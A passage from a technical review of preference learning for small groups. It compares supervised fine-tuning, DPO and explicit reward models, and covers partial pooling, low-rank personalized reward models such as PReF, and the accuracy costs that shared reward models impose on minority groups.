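Models did worse when none of the budget went to SFT, especially in maths. Putting even less than 10% of the budget into SFT before DPO improved results on the maths test by 15 to 20%. To find out why, Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of the models' maths responses. The untuned model often gave an answer with no working. After DPO on 10,000 comparisons, it showed more steps but didn't follow the required format and was hardly more accurate. Its responses averaged 568 characters, compared with 457 in the training data, and some kept repeating the same line. A model trained on 1,000 worked answers and then 9,000 comparisons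 followed the format and averaged 446 characters.

DPO penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, and worked solutions were improbable under the starting model. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the penalty and helped slightly, which is consistent with this explanation. SFT has no such penalty, so a few worked solutions can quickly change the format of the model's answers.

The threshold of 1,000 assumes that an answer and a comparison cost the same. When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o produce the maths data, an answer cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011. For human annotators, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a written answer and $0.67 for a comparison. They also simulated a range of prices, from answers costing ten times as much as comparisons to answers costing a fifth as much. SFT was worthwhile mainly when the budget was small or answers were much cheaper than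 comparisons. In a survey, choosing an option takes no more effort than comparing two responses, so cost is rarely a reason to prefer comparisons.

This is only indirect evidence about reward models, because DPO and the related Kahneman-Tversky optimization, the preference methods used, both train the language model without a separate reward model. Training an explicit reward model might have made better use of the same comparisons.

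DPO may also have been undertrained on the smallest training sets. Raghavendra and colleagues trained it with a tenth of SFT's learning rate and two passes through the data in batches of 16, which comes to about 13 updates for 100 examples. DPO usually does need a lower learning rate than SFT, but so few small updates may have changed the model too little to show how much it could learn from the comparisons. Even the smallest training set, with 100 examples, is at least five times the size of what each group supplied in the survey experiment.

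### Seven pieces of writing from one author

An experiment from 2024 used samples closer in size to a small group's. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, trained models to write like a particular person from seven examples of that person's writing. Their method, DITTO, starts with SFT and then manufactures comparisons:

1. Fine-tune the model on the seven texts for a limited number of steps.
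2. Have the model write its own responses to the same seven prompts, and assume that the author's text is better than each of them.
3. Train the model on these comparisons with DPO, then generate new responses and repeat.

A small part of each batch compares the author's texts with responses from earlier versions of the model, or compares responses from later versions with those from earlier versions. The method can produce as many comparisons as needed without further input from the author.

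Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on ten writers of emails and blog posts and ten writers of news articles, using an instruction-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged which of two generated texts was closer to a real text by the same writer. In a separate study, 16 people each wrote four emails and then chose between new emails generated by different methods, without knowing which method had produced which. The table gives each method's average win rate against the others.

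| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles | Judged by the writers themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, examples in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% | not tested |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% | not tested |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |

SFT on seven texts beat putting the same texts in the same model's prompt, and DITTO's manufactured comparisons added another 15 points for emails and blog posts and 9 for news articles. This is compatible with the finding that small budgets should go entirely to SFT, because Raghavendra and colleagues had to give up one answer for every comparison they collected, while DITTO's comparisons required no extra annotation and most used one of the author's own texts as the preferred response. If a group has a few answers, the best use of DPO may therefore be to learn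 more from those answers.

SPIN, an earlier method, also treats a model's own responses as the rejected ones, but after each round it replaces the starting model in the DPO penalty with the latest version. When Shaikh and colleagues made the same change to DITTO, its win rate on emails and blog posts fell from 70.1% to 45.8%. They suspect overfitting, because a penalty that moves with the model doesn't stop it from drifting further towards the seven texts. Even with the penalty fixed, training for more than six rounds made the results worse.

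### DPO against an explicit reward model: is judging easier than writing?

An explicit reward model adds a step, and it can't add information about people's preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that in an idealized case the step changes nothing. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly those scores that are log-probabilities of some policy. Fitting it to the comparisons then gives

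$$\hat r(x,y)=\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that direct fitting would have found. The next step looks for the policy with the highest expected score plus entropy, a bonus for spreading probability over many responses. The solution is proportional to $e^{\hat r(x,y)}$, which is $\hat\pi$ again. The proof assumes perfect optimization. A version with a penalty for leaving a starting model also assumes that the policy can represent the ideal solution.

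Swamy and colleagues found that training a separate reward model first improved the results when they trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. They trained one policy with DPO on human comparisons. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the summaries with the highest and lowest scores. Both policies started from the same model and took the same number of training steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether training used all the comparisons or only a fraction of them.

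Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations and found most support for the idea that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model scores a finished text, while a policy has to choose each next word, taking into account how good the possible continuations are. If neural networks learn simple functions from less data, the reward model will be more accurate than the implicit reward in DPO. The second stage then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

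If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When the summaries were only two words long, the reward-model route gained about one point. When they graded full summaries by how much of the wording matched a human-written reference, the reward-model route gained nothing. A reward model would have to learn the reference to predict that grade, and a model that has learned the reference can copy it out.

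### What theory predicts for weak models and small samples

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) analyses what happens when one of the models is too limited to represent the right answer. It first assumes unlimited comparisons.

- If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the ideal policy, training a reward model first does at least as well as DPO. The policy can still find the best compromise available to it.
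- If the policy is good enough but the reward model isn't, DPO does at least as well, because the policy inherits the reward model's errors.
- If both are too limited, either method can win. They tie if the reward model can represent exactly the same preferences as the policy's implicit reward.

With only 20 examples, a per-group reward model and DPO are both weak, so the reward model's weakness alone is not a reason to prefer DPO. Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters and found that DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model's layers. However, they used an online version of DPO, which needs continual judgments of its own new responses. A second reward model supplied those judgments, and a small group could not supply that many.

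For limited data, Shi and colleagues constructed an example in which the explicit reward model needs fewer comparisons. A response consists of two words, $a$ and then $b$. The true reward is the sum of a part $r_1(a)$ that depends on only $k$ of the first word's $d$ features and a simple part $r_2(a,b)$. The reward model can learn $r_1$ as it is. DPO has to learn how good a first word is once a second word has followed it:

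$$q(a)=r_1(a)+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid a)}\bigl[e^{r_2(a,b)/\beta}\bigr]$$

The expectation depends on which outputs the starting model tends to produce, so $q$ can involve all $d$ features even though $r_1$ involves only a few. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's squared error shrinks roughly like $k\log d/n$, and DPO's shrinks roughly like $d/n$.

To estimate the size of the advantage, we can set $d$ to 4,096 and $k$ to 5% of that, which is within the 4.2 to 7.5% range Shi and colleagues cite from an earlier experiment. Then $k\log d$ is about 1,700, so DPO would need about 2.4 times as many comparisons if the unknown constants are similar. With 20 comparisons, $(k\log d)/n$ is about 85 and $d/n$ is about 205, both far too large to guarantee anything. The proof that DPO can't do better than $d/n$ also applies only when $n$ is on the order of $d^2$, or about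 17 million here. And the faster rate requires an estimator designed to find the few features that matter, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't use.

Their experiment used 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of which response was better or safer. As the number fell, explicit reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards. This agrees with the theory, but the smallest sample was 50 times the size of a group's 20 examples.

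### Wording and meaning

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give a different reason for DPO's less accurate rewards. They argue that an implicit reward depends too much on the exact words of the training responses. Their analysis keeps the embeddings fixed and looks at a single training step on a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. For an explicit reward model, the score of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes in proportion to

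$$\phi(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\bigl(\phi(x,y_c)-\phi(x,y_r)\bigr)$$

Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a paraphrase of the chosen response usually gains as well.

The implicit reward, by contrast, can fail to rank words that weren't in the training data. When each response is one word, a language model gives word $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{u_y\cdot\phi(x)}$, where $u_y$ is a list of weights for that word. A comparison depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so training on "yes" over "no" changes the weights for those two words but not for "agreed" and "refused". If neither "agreed" nor "refused" was in the training data, the gap between their implicit rewards stays at zero however long the model trains, and accuracy is 50%. Razin and colleagues proved this for one-word responses and fixed embeddings, when both kinds of reward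 model can fit the training data perfectly. An explicit reward model can rank the same unseen words correctly if the embeddings arrange them well.

Razin and colleagues then trained all the weights of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreeing with a statement over disagreeing with it, using four sentences that expressed agreement and four that expressed disagreement. Both explicit and implicit reward models were perfect on new statements paired with the same eight sentences. When the sentences were paraphrased, the explicit reward models still got everything right, but the implicit ones got only 2% right, far below chance, because making one way of agreeing more probable had made other ways of agreeing less probable.

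With ordinary training data, the difference was smaller and sometimes reversed. The table gives average accuracy across six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat responses, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
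| Maths | New maths responses | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths responses from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues found that explicit reward models did better than implicit ones on unfamiliar wording, but the implicit ones were 10 points more accurate when the subject changed from chat to maths and code. They leave the reason for the second result to later research. That result matters for small groups because their few examples rarely cover every subject.

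Razin and colleagues also dispute part of the argument that judging is easier than writing. For an implicit reward to score correct answers above wrong ones by a margin of $\delta$, the policy's probability of a correct answer needs to grow by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$ the factor is 148, so an answer with a probability of one in a billion only needs to reach 148 in a billion. The policy can recognize such answers without ever producing one. They confirmed this with routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. An implicit reward model generated no correct routes but recognized them 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an explicit one.

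The need to write good responses therefore can't explain why implicit rewards are less accurate. Razin and colleagues accept that it may still explain why policies trained through an explicit reward model write better. The two-word summaries are some evidence that it does, because shortening the summaries probably wouldn't fix the problem if sensitivity to wording were the only cause.

### The group can supply answers

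SFT needs examples to imitate. If a group supplies only comparisons, a developer can fine-tune on the chosen responses, but this discards the rejected ones and trains the model to imitate the chosen response even when both were poor. For example, if someone picks the less stiff of two stiff emails, a reward model can learn from the comparison that they prefer less stiffness, but SFT would train the model to imitate an email that is still stiff.

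A comparison also contains at most one bit of information. Choosing one of four survey options gives at most two bits, and a whole email shows the writer's choice of tone, length, greeting and vocabulary. Both experiments with written answers support this. Raghavendra and colleagues found that written answers were more useful than comparisons in small samples, and Shaikh and colleagues report that DITTO would have needed about ten times as many pairwise judgments as demonstrations from a person.

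But this condition can't explain the 2023 result, because both methods learned from the same answers.

### There are only a few possible answers

With four survey options, the right scores are enough to compute the right probabilities, so judging is no easier than answering. In the privacy example, applying a softmax to the four Bradley-Terry scores gives the group's exact shares. But with 50-word replies, nobody can list every possible response and normalize the scores, and a good judge may be much easier to learn than a good writer.

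The two-word summaries fit this condition well, since the reward model's advantage almost vanished when the responses were that short. The problem with unfamiliar wording also disappears if every question uses the same few answers. Razin and colleagues note that Im and Li proved, under similar assumptions, that implicit reward models can generalize well to new prompts when the responses are the same as in training.

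All of this evidence concerns DPO, not SFT. A small answer set removes two reasons why a reward model might do better, but it doesn't give SFT an advantage. That advantage most likely comes from starting with a language model that can already answer the questions.

Reusing answer labels across questions can also mislead SFT. If the options are lettered, "A" means something different in each question. With 15 questions, SFT may learn that a group tends to choose A because the strongest opinion happened to come first. Shuffling the options during training would prevent this, but the options would lose their natural order.

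### The base model is already close to the group

The evidence suggests that SFT can do better even when the base model predicts a group poorly, although its head start should help most with groups the model already predicts well. In 2023, SFT beat the reward model even with Llama2, whose default answers were worse than a uniform guess. In the maths experiment, SFT had its clearest advantage over DPO when the untuned model was furthest from the desired format.

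The base model seems to need the relevant knowledge or skill already, even if it doesn't yet use it in the right way. Worked maths answers can teach a model to show the steps of arithmetic it can already do. How much SFT can change a model also depends on the number of examples. Shaikh and colleagues repeated their experiment with a Mistral model that hadn't learned to follow instructions. After SFT on the seven texts, this model won only 10.4% of its comparisons with DITTO, which had started from the instruction-following version. Seven texts were too few to teach both how to carry out a request and how one person writes.

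For a group with 20 survey answers, a base model that understands the questions and puts its probability on the listed options is probably a close enough starting point for SFT. It is less clear whether the model also has to share the group's opinions. Zhao and colleagues could have tested this by comparing SFT's lead over the reward model in each group with the accuracy of the base model's default answers for that group, but they published no such breakdown.

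### Nobody needs the scores for anything else

To predict a group's survey answers with a reward model, its scores must be turned back into shares, which can reduce accuracy, as the softmax may have done in 2023.

A reward model's scores become useful when there are new responses to judge. In the summarization experiment, Swamy and colleagues improved a policy already trained with DPO by ranking its new summaries with a reward model. They trained the reward model on the same human comparisons as the policy and used no new ones. They also got better summaries when they used explicit rather than implicit reward models to pick the best of several.

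An SFT model can also rank new responses by the probability it assigns them, but probability is a poor measure of quality for long texts. If the model gives each word a probability of one half on average, a 20-word response is about 1,000 times less probable than an equally natural 10-word response, so the ranking mostly favours short answers. Dividing the log-probability by the number of words removes that bias, but the result still measures how typical a response is, and a group may prefer an unusual one.

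This condition has the strongest theoretical support and the least direct evidence. A good test would be to train an SFT model and a reward model on the same 20 answers, then use both to predict new answers and to choose among newly written responses. If the condition is right, SFT should be better at predicting, but its advantage should shrink or disappear at choosing. With so few examples, though, the reward model might do worse at both.

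### How supervised fine-tuning fails on few examples

SFT does well on average, but its results vary widely between people. In the DITTO experiment, its win rate on emails and blog posts ranged from 18% for one author to 86% for another, and it was below 50% for four of the ten. For three authors, putting the same seven texts in the same model's prompt worked better than SFT. DITTO's own win rates ranged only from 58% to 82%, so the seven texts contained enough information to do reasonably well for everyone. Testing SFT on a single author could therefore have given a misleading picture of how well it works.

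SFT can also become overconfident, particularly when the group is a single person. Each question then has one answer, and the loss keeps falling as the probability of that answer approaches 100%. Suppose the model learns to put 97% on its favourite of four options and 1% on each of the others, and its favourite is right on 60% of new questions. Its average loss is

$$-0.6\log 0.97-0.4\log 0.01\approx 1.86$$

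which is worse than the 1.39 of a uniform guess, although a uniform guess is right only a quarter of the time. If the model put 60% on the same favourite and divided the rest equally, its loss would be 1.11. For larger groups, training on the shares makes this less likely.

In their survey *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data*, Szep, Rueckert and colleagues (2024) warn that fine-tuning on a few examples risks overfitting, poor generalization and catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses skills it had before. Adjusting all of a model's weights is also often unstable when data are scarce, they write. Methods that adjust only a small fraction of the weights, such as LoRA, lower the risk of forgetting. But Szep and colleagues describe LoRA as reliably matching full fine-tuning with more than 10,000 examples, and they report that the methods that do best with very little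 data are more sensitive to their training settings. A group with 20 examples can set aside almost none of them for choosing those settings.

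## Should a small group have its own reward model or share one?

A shared reward model, trained on everybody's examples, learns the average preference of the people who supplied them. If a small group's preferences differ from that average, the model has an error for that group, called bias, that more examples from everybody else won't reduce. A flexible model trained only on the group's own examples has little bias, but its predictions depend on which few examples the group happened to supply. This random error, called variance, shrinks as the group supplies more data.

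A mixture of the two is usually best, and for a single survey question we can calculate how much weight to give the group's own answers.

### Partial pooling

Suppose many groups answer the same yes/no question. The share who say yes varies between groups, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. In one group, $n$ randomly chosen members answer, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single answer. The group's own average, $\bar y$, has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. If we ignore the group's answers and use the population average $\mu$, the squared error is $\tau^2$ on average across groups. A mixture of the two is

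$$\hat\theta=w\,\bar y+(1-w)\,\mu$$

and because the two errors are independent, its expected squared error is

$$w^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+(1-w)^2\,\tau^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight for the group's own data:

$$w=\frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

This method is called partial pooling. For a question that splits people roughly in half, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.25. If the groups' true shares have a standard deviation of 5 points, $\tau^2$ is 0.0025, and the average of 25 respondents from a group gets a weight of only 0.2. If 60% of those respondents say yes, compared with 50% of the population, the best estimate for the group is 52%.

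| Respondents | Weight on the group's own average | Typical error of own average | Typical error of population average | Typical error of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 10.0 points | 5.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 0.50 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 0.80 | 2.5 points | 5.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 2,500 | 0.96 | 1.0 point | 5.0 points | 1.0 point |

The group's own average is a better estimate than the population's only when the group has more than about 100 respondents. This threshold is $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, so it depends heavily on how much groups disagree. If the groups' shares had a standard deviation of 15 points instead of 5, the threshold would fall to about 11.

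Partial pooling is best on average across groups, but not for every group. For a group with 25 respondents whose true share is 15 points from the population average, the partially pooled estimate is typically wrong by 12 points, while the group's own average would typically be wrong by 10. In this example, partial pooling is worse than the group's own average for any group whose true share is more than about 12 points from the population average.

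The spread between groups, $\tau$, also has to be estimated from data. With 25 respondents in each of 20 groups, the measured averages would have a variance of about 125 squared points, of which 100 is sampling error and 25 is real disagreement. But a variance estimated from 20 groups is typically off by about a third, which here is 40 squared points. The estimate of $\tau^2$ could easily be zero, which would give the group's own answers no weight, or 65, which would nearly double their weight to 0.39.

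### The same problem in marketing

Marketing researchers faced this problem long before reward models existed. In conjoint analysis, people choose between products that differ in price, brand and other features, and the researcher infers how much each feature matters to each person. Someone might answer a dozen questions about products with a dozen features, which is too few to estimate that person's preferences reliably on their own. But averaging everyone's answers loses the differences between customers that the seller wants to know about.

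In the 1990s, researchers began to solve this with hierarchical Bayes, which treats each person's list of weights as a draw from a population distribution and estimates the distribution along with the individuals. If the distribution is normal, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $T$, the most probable weights $w_u$ for person $u$ minimize

$$\sum_{i}L_{\text{BT}}(w_u;\,i)+\tfrac12\,(w_u-\mu)^\top T^{-1}(w_u-\mu)$$

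where the sum runs over the person's own choices. Someone who has answered nothing gets the average weights, and someone who has answered a great deal gets almost exactly their own best fit. The method also borrows more where people are alike. If everyone dislikes high prices about equally but tastes in brands vary, a few answers can change a person's brand weights a lot while barely changing the price weight.

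A language model's embedding has far more features than a product does. With 4,096 dimensions, $T$ has about 8.4 million separate entries, too many to estimate accurately from most preference datasets. To use the same idea in a reward model, researchers first have to reduce the number of features on which people differ.

### A few shared functions and a short list of weights

A low-rank reward model does this by assuming that everyone's preferences are mixtures of the same few base reward functions, like the shared scoring directions in PerSPL. The reward for user $u$ is

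$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

One base function $\phi_j$ might score how formal a response is and another how long it is. Only the $J$ weights differ between users, so learning about a new user means estimating only perhaps six or eight numbers.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, built a system of this kind called PReF. Training the base functions starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. Each known entry records which response the user preferred. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, finds the $J$ patterns that account for most of the variation in the table. A small language model learns to predict these patterns from the text of the responses, and further training adjusts the base functions and the users' weights together.

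For a new user, PReF keeps the base functions fixed and changes only the weights. It chooses each question to reduce uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 chosen at random.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with a shared reward model and with a separate model for each user. They used two datasets:

- Attributes has 84 users played by GPT-4o. Each has two traits, such as a preference for concise and formal responses.
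- The other dataset uses the profiles of 1,500 real people from PRISM, an international survey of chatbot users. GPT-4o again made the choices, because the original participants had not judged the same pairs of responses.

With fewer than 10 answers from a new user, PReF's ROC AUC (how well its scores rank responses) was 10 to 15% higher than the shared model's. Responses chosen with PReF also had a higher win rate over unpersonalized ones, by around 10% on the PRISM profiles and over 25% on Attributes.

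The per-user models needed more than 500 comparisons from one user to reach their full accuracy, about 25 times as many as PReF needed. With 5 to 40 comparisons, they did best when Shenfeld and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the scoring head. Training the whole model was worthwhile only with more than 100 comparisons and a very low learning rate.

The 25-fold saving applies to each new user once the base functions have been trained on other users' comparisons. On Attributes, each simulated user supplied 100 comparisons, and the PRISM version used about 110,000 in total. A group with 20 comparisons and no access to other people's data would not get this saving.

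Attributes also makes a shared model look worse than it might elsewhere. Its 84 users cover every possible combination of two traits, so for each user who likes long responses, another likes short ones. Their preferences largely cancel out, and a shared model learns an average that is of little use to anyone.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. PReF learned each volunteer's weights from 15 choices. Each volunteer then made 15 more choices between an ordinary GPT-4o response and a personalized revision of it. They chose the personalized response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. Some volunteers preferred it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The study had no control in which people saw a response revised to suit somebody else, so part of the gain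 may have come from revision itself.

### When is it worth telling people apart?

A shared reward model loses nothing if people have the same preferences, even if each person's answers are noisy. In Barreto and colleagues' example of a 51–49 split, each user consistently prefers one response, so predictions tailored to each user would always be right. If every user instead preferred the first response 51% of the time, tailoring would not help. The overall data look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires labels that identify the raters.

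Barreto and colleagues' bound, which favours many raters over many examples from each, puts a number on the cost of using few raters. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap between a fixed model's training loss and its loss across the whole population is at most

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

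Here $m$ is the number of raters and $n$ the number of examples from each. $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of the loss within a rater's examples, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss between raters. If $V_{\text{within}}$ is 0.04, $V_{\text{between}}$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the gap could be as large as 0.15 with 1,000 comparisons from 20 raters, but is at most 0.02 with one comparison from each of 1,000 raters.

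Training chooses the best of many possible models instead of testing a fixed one, so Barreto and colleagues also prove a version in which $g$ grows with the logarithm of the number of essentially different models to choose from. Allowing a model to treat users differently increases that number. If all users agree, this flexibility has no benefit, and the model may need more data to do as well as one without it.

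In practice, a low-rank model needs several comparisons from each rater, because a single comparison provides very little information about six or eight weights.

Barreto and colleagues' low-rank model, the reward-feature model, has the same structure as PReF. They tested it on simulated users who each either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs, which gives 8,192 possible users. The model was not given these properties and had to learn its own features from the raters' comparisons. With 10 comparisons from a new user, it predicted about 70% of that user's choices.

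They also took an ordinary shared reward model and retrained only its final layer on the new user's 10 comparisons. This did no better than the unchanged shared model, apparently because training without rater labels had discarded the features on which people differed. Small neural networks fitted to the 10 comparisons also did poorly, probably because they had too many parameters. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of 2024, did no better than chance with the same 10 comparisons in their prompts.

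These users had strong and often opposite tastes. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as the users. They trained on all but one of these, then adapted to the one left out with 50 examples. The reward-feature model usually matched or beat the shared one.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

PReF settles on a single list of weights for each user, whether the user has answered 5 questions or 50. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represent a user by a normal distribution instead. A small network turns each of the user's comparisons into a distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the method combines them so that the more certain ones count for more:

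$$\mu_u=\frac{\sum_i\mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2},\qquad \sigma_u^2=\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

The variance of a user's distribution shrinks as the user supplies more comparisons. Each base reward function also has a distribution in the same space, and the functions whose distributions are nearest the user's get the most weight. A training penalty keeps users' distributions close to those of the base functions, which brings in information from other users.

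The predicted probability depends on how much the base functions disagree about a pair of responses. If $\mu_\Delta$ is the weighted average of their score gaps and $\sigma_\Delta^2$ the weighted variance, the probability of preferring the first response is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_\Delta}{\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma_\Delta^2/8}}\right)$$

Suppose a user weights two base functions equally, and the gaps are 3 and −1. The average gap of 1 would normally give a probability of 73%, but the variance of 4 lowers this to 65%. The width of the user's own distribution affects the result only through the weights.

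Lee and colleagues compared their method with a shared reward model and several low-rank ones. In one test, each of 2,000 simulated users had preferences based on a mixture of 10 reward models, and most users followed one of the 10 almost entirely. Half the users took part in training and supplied 45 comparisons each. The rest were new and supplied 9 each.

| Method | Accuracy for training users | Accuracy for new users |
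|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% |
| Variational reward factorization | 95.6% | 95.1% |

In Lee and colleagues' test, PReF scored 4 points higher than the shared model for users with 45 comparisons and 9 points lower for users with 9. PReF's original tests had found a clear advantage with so few comparisons. But the users in Lee and colleagues' test had much more in common, which made the shared model hard to beat, and PReF could not select the questions they answered.

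PReF's penalty on large weights for new users may also have contributed. It pulls the weights towards zero, as if the user had no preferences, whereas partial pooling would pull them towards the average user's weights. On Attributes this makes little difference, because opposite tastes cancel and the average is close to zero. When users mostly agree, the average is the best available guess for a new user, and pulling towards zero ignores it.

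The gains were much smaller with real people's judgments. On Reddit summaries and the original PRISM conversations, variational reward factorization was only about 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate for new users than the shared model, which was about 60% accurate. On PRISM, it improved the predicted probabilities more than it improved accuracy. The average gap between the predicted probability of a choice and how often people made it fell from 8.4 to 2.7 points.

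### How disagreement and the amount of data change the answer

Partial pooling predicts that a group should rely more on its own data when groups disagree more and when it has more examples. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, varied both. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets with very different amounts of disagreement:

- P-SOUPS has six simulated users with deliberately opposed tastes. They disagree about every pair of responses.
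- Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as its users. At least one differs from the others on 87% of pairs, but a dissenting minority of 30% or more is rare.
- The Reddit summaries have five real annotators, and each agrees with the majority on 81 to 87% of pairs.

The table compares a shared reward model, a separate model for each user, and a compromise that Dong and colleagues call a personalized reward model. The compromise is a single model with a learned code for each user. The model is trained partly to predict each user's choices and partly to predict choices without knowing the user.

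| Dataset | Training examples | Shared | Separate | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 1,000 | 50% | 74% | 55% |
| P-SOUPS | 50,000 | 49% | 80% | 86% |
| Personal-LLM | 1,000 | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| Personal-LLM | 100,000 | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| Reddit summaries | 1,000 | 59% | 56% | 57% |
| Reddit summaries | 35,000 | 64% | 62% | 68% |

On P-SOUPS, the shared model's error was almost entirely bias. It stayed at chance even with 50 times as much data, because opposite preferences left it nothing to learn. Separate models were far better even with the smallest training set. On the Reddit summaries, where people mostly agreed, the shared model was slightly ahead at both sizes. Its two-point lead with 35,000 examples doesn't fit the theory, which predicts that separate models should catch up, but it may be noise.

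The compromise was the most accurate on all three datasets when it had plenty of data. But with 1,000 examples from the P-SOUPS users, it was 19 points less accurate than separate models. It had to learn how users differed as well as what each one liked. When users contradict each other, other people's data can mislead a model that hasn't yet learned to tell them apart.

Even if 1,000 examples were divided among eight users, each user would have 125, several times what a group supplied in Zhao and colleagues' survey experiment. The separate models' success on P-SOUPS therefore doesn't show that 20 examples would have been enough.

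In another test, with less data, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the shared model for one pass on 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from a new Personal-LLM user. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 74% to between 71 and 73%. Starting from a shared model therefore isn't enough to make a user's few examples helpful. The training also has to limit how much those examples can change the model, as low-rank models do by leaving only a few weights to train.

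### Who bears the error

Average accuracy can improve while accuracy for a minority falls. User 8, one of the eight Personal-LLM users, agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared model predicted this user's choices with 35% accuracy, so the opposite of its predictions would have been right more often.

| Model | Average accuracy, users 1 to 7 | Accuracy, user 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 77% | 35% |
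| Separate | 82% | 71% |
| Compromise | 88% | 57% |

Replacing the separate models with the compromise lowered accuracy by 14 points for user 8 and raised it by an average of nearly 6 points for the other seven users. A developer who looked only at the average across all eight users would have seen a 3-point improvement. GPO was the most accurate method for user 8, at 81%, but it scored below chance for two other users.

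In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed how quickly a minority loses influence over a shared reward model. They trained one on comparisons from two groups of simulated users with different preferences and varied each group's share of users.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
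| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

Most of the damage to the smaller group occurred at a ratio of only 2 to 1. Even a sizable minority can lose out, because a model that can't tell the groups apart does best by predicting the larger group's preference whenever the two conflict.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower limit on this error for reward models with linear scores. If $\theta$ is the shared model's weight vector, $\theta_g$ the group's own ideal one, and $\eta_g$ the group's share of the population, then

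$$\lVert\theta-\theta_g\rVert\ge\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_g)}{4D}$$

where $D$ is the greatest length of an embedding and $\epsilon$ measures how much more distinctive the group's preferences are than those of other groups. The number of examples doesn't appear in the formula, since this error remains even with unlimited data. A small, unusual group faces the highest limit because its $\eta_g$ is low and its $\epsilon$ is high.

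The same group also has the noisiest model if it trains its own, since it has the fewest examples. A large group does reasonably well either way because it has enough data for its own model and dominates a shared one.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether fitting reward models to particular users makes the models less safe. They took a reward model that identified the safer response 92% of the time on a standard benchmark, fine-tuned it on users' preferences, and tested it again.

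| Fine-tuning data | Safety accuracy, shared model | Safety accuracy, separate models |
|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 70% | 82% |
| Personal-LLM | 83% | 88% |
| Reddit summaries | 87% | 93% |

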